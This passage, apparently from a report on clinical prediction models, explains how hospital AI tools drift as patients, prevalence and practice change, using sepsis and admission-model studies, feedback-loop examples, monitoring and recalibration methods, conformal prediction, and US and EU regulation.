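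A language barrier probably does most harm when a patient has no interpreter and symptoms are left out of the record. Neither test covers this, because the researchers changed a label and left the symptoms as they were. To measure the effect, a hospital would have to compare the notes nurses write with and without an interpreter present, and run the model on both.

Hospitals could delete details such as psychiatric history before a language model reads the record. That would prevent some harmful changes in its output, but it would also hide useful facts, such as a previous overdose or a drug that affects the heart. Using software to rewrite stigmatising phrases in neutral language would lose less information, but some of the effect would remain because a neutral sentence can still show that the patient comes in every week.

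## What happens when patients, hospitals or practice change

A model can work well when a hospital starts using it and misclassify patients two years later, even if its software hasn't changed. It still applies what it learned from earlier patients, but illnesses, staff and record systems have changed. Researchers call this mismatch between a model's training data and the data it receives in use "distribution shift".

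### Four ways a model goes out of date

| What changes | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who arrives | A large care home opens nearby | The model has to judge kinds of patient it has rarely seen |
| How common the outcome is | A flu wave ends | The predicted risks are too high for almost everyone |
| What the inputs mean | The laboratory reports results in new units | The same number now stands for a different risk |
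| What staff do because of the model | Nurses treat flagged patients early | The records no longer show what would have happened without an alert |

A change in units is the easiest to fix. If a laboratory switches from reporting creatinine in milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre, a healthy value of 1.0 becomes 88. A model built for the old units would then classify healthy kidneys as failing. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* points out that correcting such technical errors can restore a model without retraining.

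Changes in practice are harder to spot. If a hospital opens a same-day clinic, a patient who would once have stayed overnight goes home, although her triage record looks the same. Coding can change too. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports that predicted risks drifted away from observed rates for sepsis and delirium, which the researchers had identified from billing codes at discharge. They suspected that coding had changed because they did not see the same problem with kidney injury, which they had defined by laboratory values, but they did not test this explanation.

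### When an outcome becomes rarer

The imaginary model that introduced PPV earlier, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, had a PPV of 14% because only 20 of 1,000 patients were ill. Suppose 100 had been ill at first and the number then fell to 20:

| | 10% of patients ill | 2% of patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 20 |
| Ill patients flagged | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
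| PPV | 47% | 14% |

In general,

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

where prevalence is the share of patients with the outcome. Nurses would find that about one alert in seven is right, when it used to be almost one in two. The model is no worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones, so its AUROC stays the same and a hospital that monitors only the AUROC would miss the problem.

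If nothing else has changed, developers can correct the predicted risks with a simple rule. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and

new odds = old odds × (odds at the new prevalence ÷ odds at the old prevalence)

A patient with a predicted risk of 30% when 10% of patients were ill would have a risk of about 7% once only 2% are. This adjustment assumes that ill and healthy patients each look the same as they did before, which isn't true when a new disease appears.

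### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

The clearest example of a sudden change comes from the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Wong, Cao and colleagues counted its alerts in four health systems as COVID-19 arrived (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, 2021).

| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
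| Patients with an alert each day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The number of patients fell by 35% while the number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone. But their absence can explain only part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts. Even if none of the patients who left had had an alert, that share would have reached only 14%. The other 410 daily alerts must have come from sicker patients, or from patients whose COVID-19 the model flagged as sepsis.

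The study did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Many may have been, since more than a quarter of patients in hospital with COVID-19 during the first wave moved to intensive care or died. But even a correct alert could be unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, which needs prompt antibiotics, and COVID-19 is viral. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

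### Slow and sudden drift in admission predictions

Admission models drifted too, sometimes in ways that the usual measures did not show. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 40,309 emergency attendances in Southampton, England. Its AUROC fell from 0.856 on later, pre-pandemic attendances to 0.826 on 4,726 attendances during the pandemic, but its average PPV rose.

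The two results are compatible because people with minor wounds stopped walking in. A larger share of those who still came needed a bed, so a prediction of admission was more likely to be right by chance. In an invented example, the share of patients admitted rises from 30% to 45%, sensitivity stays at 75%, and the share of patients who go home after the model wrongly predicted their admission rises from 20% to 24% of all those who go home. The model has become worse, but its PPV rises from 62% to 72%. Duckworth and colleagues found this kind of deterioration. When they held sensitivity at 75%, the model wrongly predicted admission for a larger share of the people who went home.

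They also tracked how much each input contributed to the predictions, using Shapley values, which TriageGO also uses for its explanations. Breathing rate became more influential in March 2020, before the AUROC had measurably fallen. Its influence had also risen in December 2019, possibly because of flu. A hospital could use such a rise as an early sign that its patients are changing, but would still have to check whether the predictions had got worse.

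In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on visits to a hospital near Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017. They then ran it on stored records of 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023, with and without retraining.

| | Training period | Never retrained | Retrained every six months | Retrained every three months |
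|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Average daily error in beds | 0.04 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

(The paper's abstract swaps the last two bed errors.) The AUROC of the model that wasn't retrained had improved slightly, but its forecasts of the number of beds were off by 7.4 a day, about 12% of the roughly 62 daily admissions. Nobody could predict a single day's admissions to within 0.04 beds, so overestimates and underestimates presumably cancel out in this measure. If so, the 7.4 is a persistent bias, which would do more harm than random error because a manager would make the same mistake day after day.

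Retraining every three months was not detectably better than retraining every six. Bed errors also rose gradually in both retrained versions. Williams and colleagues retrained on all the data since 2016 each time, so years of older visits could mask a recent change in admissions. The original model's worst quarter was in early 2022, when Western Australia had its first large wave of COVID-19.

Some models drift less. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found only minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in a risk score used across the US veterans' health system.

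### The same model in different hospitals

Moving a model to another hospital changes the patients it is used on. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a 2023 study by Lyons and colleagues of Epic's first sepsis model at nine hospitals in one network. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients, and that the model may be most useful in hospitals with less serious cases.

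This differs from the arithmetic above, in which a common outcome raises the PPV, because the arithmetic holds specificity constant and in real hospitals it varies. When Wong and colleagues tested Epic's revised model in 2026, they set a separate threshold in each of four health systems so that the model would find 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
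| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed to find 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth, a public hospital in Cleveland, had less than half the sepsis rate of Michigan, a referral centre for complex cases. MetroHealth still had a higher positive predictive value (the share of alerts that were correct), because its patients without sepsis set off far fewer false alarms.

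The thresholds matter most to a hospital about to adopt the model. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many of the patients it identified with a threshold of 14. Each health system had already retrained the model on its own records, so retraining alone does not make one hospital's threshold safe for another. Pacmed Critical had a similar problem and needed retraining when it moved to Leiden.

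### Why a successful alert can look like a failure

The changes described so far come from outside the software, but a model can also distort its own records by helping patients. Among 1,000 hypothetical ward patients, 50 would deteriorate without extra care. The model flags 100 patients, including 30 of those 50. Staff treat the flagged patients and prevent 20 of the 30 deteriorations.

| | Without treatment | In the records after treatment |
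|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 33% |
| PPV | 30% | 10% |

The alerts did what the hospital wanted, but anyone who checked them against the records would conclude that the model had become much worse. Managers might then switch it off, and 20 of the next 1,000 patients would deteriorate when the alerts could have prevented it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a victim of its own success.

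Retraining can make this misunderstanding harmful. In the new records, patients with the warning signs have a 10% risk instead of 30% because early treatment lowered it. If the hospital sends alerts for risks above 15%, a model retrained on these records will stop flagging such patients. Staff will then no longer treat them early, and their risk will return to 30%.

The best-known estimate of how much models can deteriorate comes from a simulation with records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions, summarised in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). In the simulation, a model for predicting deaths lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after being retrained once on records that its own use had altered. A new model for predicting deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when it was trained after the hospital had started using a model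 for kidney injury.

Almost all the evidence for this effect comes from simulations, where researchers choose how often staff respond and how well treatment works. With the benefits real deployments have reported, the distortion would often be modest. If an alert programme prevented 16% of bad outcomes among flagged patients, about the size of Kaiser's reduction in deaths, a true PPV of 14% would appear as 12%. This gap could still mislead a hospital closely comparing two models, and the error can grow with each retraining.

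### Correcting for the patients whom alerts saved

If a hospital knew how many bad outcomes its alerts had prevented, it could put them back:

true PPV = recorded PPV + (outcomes prevented ÷ patients flagged)

In the invented example, this gives 10% + 20 ÷ 100 = 30%, the correct answer. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) derives this and similar corrections for sensitivity and specificity. Nobody can count prevented outcomes directly, so Ansari and colleagues estimate the number from the increase in treatment and the benefit of each treatment. If alerts led to 80 extra treatments and each cut a patient's risk by 25 percentage points, the estimate is 20 prevented outcomes.

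The corrected figures matched the true ones in simulations. On real wards, their accuracy depends on the estimate of how much treatment helps, which is as hard to learn from hospital records as the benefit of an intensive-care bed. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, but most ward scores update many times a day.

Ansari and colleagues compare it with three alternatives:

- **Withholding some alerts at random.** This shows how well the model predicts when nobody acts on it, but it may deny patients a warning that staff have come to rely on.
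- **Tracking deaths and other outcomes instead of accuracy.** This measures what matters most, but outcomes also change with the seasons, staffing and new treatments.
- **Adding treatment to the model's inputs.** This can backfire, because treated patients are usually sicker and the model may learn that treatment is a sign of danger.

If the model influences care only through alerts, the share of unflagged patients who deteriorate needs no correction, because it is the same with or without the model (20 out of 900 in the example). A rise in that share is therefore a useful warning that the model is missing more people, though it could also mean that ward care has worsened.

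### When a harmful model looks accurate

Feedback can also flatter a model, and this is more dangerous when beds are scarce. Suppose an intensive-care unit treats two groups of 100 patients, and then starts to reserve its beds for patients with a good predicted chance of survival:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, good predicted survival | 60 survive in intensive care | 60 survive in intensive care |
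| Group B, poor predicted survival | 30 survive in intensive care | 10 survive on a ward |
| Model's AUROC | 0.65 | 0.77 |

When a hospital uses a model to decide who gets a treatment, more patients can die while the model's AUROC improves, because withholding treatment from the group with the worse predicted outcome widens the difference between the groups. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved that this always happens if everyone previously received the treatment, the treatment helps everyone, and the hospital now gives it only to the group with the better predicted outcome. The proof covers a simple case with two groups, but their numerical experiments showed the same pattern when treatment helped some patients and harmed others.

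Balcarcel and colleagues give a similar example involving a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts 9% survival for transplant patients with failing lungs, and the hospital offers the machine only to patients whose predicted survival is above 10%. The transplant patients die without it, and the model, retrained on those deaths, predicts 0%. If the machines later improve, nobody will find out that these patients could now survive.

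van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that a model whose predicted risks match observed outcomes both before and after launch has not changed any outcomes through the decisions it was meant to guide. Good calibration after launch can therefore mean that staff ignored the model. For tools that influence treatment, a hospital needs to measure what happens to patients as well as accuracy, preferably with a randomised comparison.

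### Silent running and local checks

Before launch, a hospital can run a model on live patients without showing anyone the results. This silent running avoids feedback because staff cannot act on the predictions. It also shows how many alerts to expect and reveals the gaps and delays in the records described earlier. The hospital can then choose a threshold that suits its own patients and staff.

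The main drawback of such a check is the time it takes. A hospital needs around 370 sepsis cases to estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 percentage points. If 3.3% of patients have sepsis, as in the three Boston-area hospitals studied by Tuttle and colleagues, it would need about 11,000 visits to find that many. A large emergency department might see that many patients in a month or two, while a small one might need most of a year. Separate checks for smaller groups of patients would take longer.

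Hospitals have little guidance on how to run silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review of published silent trials that found large differences in how researchers ran them and what they measured. Silent trials also become harder to run once staff depend on a tool. Wong and colleagues could not run both versions of Epic's sepsis model silently side by side because the hospitals were already using its alerts in patient care.

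### Watching for drift after launch

Hospitals can monitor the number of alerts, the share of missing values and the mix of complaints daily, but they can measure accuracy only weeks later, once outcomes are known. In the 24 hospitals affected by the pandemic, 15% of patients already had a sepsis alert in the third week after the first COVID-19 case, up from the usual 9%. A simple chart of daily alerts could have prompted a review about a week before Michigan paused its model.

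Few developers report what such monitoring finds. *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* (van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 14 deterioration models in live use that found published accuracy figures from after launch for only one. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review from July 2026, also found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire their models, though hospitals may check more than they publish.

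### Recalibrating, retraining and switching off

When staff find a problem through monitoring, the smallest repair that fixes it is usually the safest. Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks without changing how the model ranks patients, so it suits a model whose predicted bed totals are too high or too low. It needs less data than retraining and is easier to check. If the ranking has become worse, the hospital has to retrain the model.

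Choosing how far back the training records should go is difficult. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of intensive-care records in which retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. Repeated updates could raise the number of false alarms even when the AUROC looked stable. But the Australian bed forecasts suggest that a long history can obscure a recent change. One compromise is to use many years of records to learn how to rank patients by risk, and the last few months to set the overall level of risk. The London team did something similar when it began using the latest six weeks of data to re-estimate how soon patients reach a ward.

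Adding a new kind of data to a model can make it flag fewer of the patients who don't have that data. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated an update that added laboratory results to a model for predicting admission three hours after arrival. In 78,475 stored emergency visits, they compared two versions that each flagged the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk. A version retrained on the old inputs flagged 18.8% of the admitted patients who had no laboratory results yet. The version with laboratory data flagged only 4.2% of them, although it found more admitted patients overall. The results were almost the same at a second hospital.

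Much of this happens because the list has a fixed length, so patients whose scores rise after abnormal blood tests displace others. The model also treats a missing test as a sign of health, as a sepsis model can with lactate. A feverish patient could then drop off the list because the department was too busy to take blood. Siddappa and colleagues recovered most or all of the loss by using separate thresholds for patients with and without results, so that untested patients kept their former share of the list. This reduced overall accuracy very little, but nobody has yet tried the fix in live use.

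Sometimes the right response is to switch the model off, as Michigan did. This is much easier if the hospital has decided in advance who can switch it off, what would trigger that decision and what staff will use instead. A ward can return to NEWS within hours if nurses still know how to score it. The hospital can also keep the model running without showing staff its output, to check whether its performance recovers.

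### Methods that promise a fixed error rate

Some researchers hope to avoid these problems with conformal prediction, a method that guarantees how often a model's output will include the true outcome. The software gives a set of plausible outcomes for each patient, such as "will have the event", "will not" or both. It uses past patients with known outcomes to calculate how wide the sets must be for, say, 90% of them to contain the true outcome. In triage, the software would clear a patient without human review only if "will not" were the only outcome in the set.

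The guarantee covers all patients together, which leaves room for most of the errors to fall on the sick. If a share π of patients have the event and the method may be wrong for a share α, then

share of events protected ≥ 1 − α ÷ π

If up to 10% of predictions may be wrong and an event affects 22.8% of patients, the guarantee ensures correct predictions for only 56% of those who have the event. For sepsis, which affects 3.3% of patients, it ensures none, because software that classified every patient as not having sepsis would be right 96.7% of the time and still meet the 90% target.

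In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an outcome becomes rarer. They took models that predict death from lung cancer within two years and applied them to 123 patients from a group with a lower death rate than the training group.

| Model based on clinical data | Before correcting for the lower death rate | After correction | Separate thresholds for deaths and survivors |
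|---|---|---|---|
| Patients sent for human review | 100% | 42.5% | 95.6% |
| Patients who died but whom the software had cleared | 0% | 39.0% | 1.7% |

Before the correction, the method was safe but saved no work. Correcting the risks for the lower death rate cut the workload by more than half, but the method then cleared 39% of the patients who went on to die. The share of all prediction sets that contained the true outcome fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. With or without the correction, a second model based on scan features cleared 41% of the patients who died, so the correction was not the only cause of these errors.

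Separate thresholds solve the problem in principle, but they need enough past cases. A 10% error limit for patients who die requires at least nine known deaths, and a 1% limit requires 99. In an emergency department where 2% of patients are critically ill, collecting 99 cases would take about 5,000 visits, and staff would need to collect new cases after a major change. The formula for the guarantee will still apply in emergency triage, but the audit's percentages will not. The audit included only 28 deaths, and predicting two-year cancer survival is a very different task.

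### The rules in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, unless it qualifies for an exemption. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses ordinary medical information.
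- It gives recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The last condition is difficult for the tools described here to meet. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software for urgent decisions as outside the exemption because people under time pressure tend to follow a recommendation without checking it. The agency relaxed its policy in January 2026 for some software that gives a single recommendation. A triage tool that lists its reasons has a better case for exemption than a sepsis score with no explanation, but a nurse with patients waiting still has only seconds to review those reasons.

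In 2024 the FDA cleared eCART, the most accurate of the six ward scores at Yale, and authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, a sepsis model from Prenosis. Epic's sepsis and deterioration models came into wide use without FDA clearance.

Regulatory authorisation does not establish that a tool helps patients. HealthDay's *huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of ai medical devices* (2026) reports that researchers found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. Most of those devices analyse medical images, so the figure is weak evidence about triage tools in particular, but it shows how rarely authorisation is based on evidence about patients' outcomes.

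### The rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act lists emergency patient triage systems among its high-risk uses in Annex III. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), an amendment has moved the date to 2 December 2027 without changing the duties. Software that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, has until August 2028. A ward alert or discharge tool is more likely to fall under that later date, while a triage tool that is also a medical device could fall under both. The EU's existing medical device rules apply in the meantime.

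Developers of a high-risk system will have to manage its risks, check that their training data are suitable, document how it works, build in human oversight and monitor it after sale. Hospitals that use one will have to follow its instructions, assign trained staff to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. They will also have to tell patients that a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Public hospitals will have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it.

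A hospital also takes on the developer's duties if it substantially modifies a system or puts another product to a high-risk use, for example by prompting a general-purpose chatbot to assign triage levels (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). Retraining could count as a substantial modification unless the developer planned for it in the original safety assessment. Before buying a triage model that it expects to retrain every six months, a hospital should therefore make sure that the assessment covers those updates.
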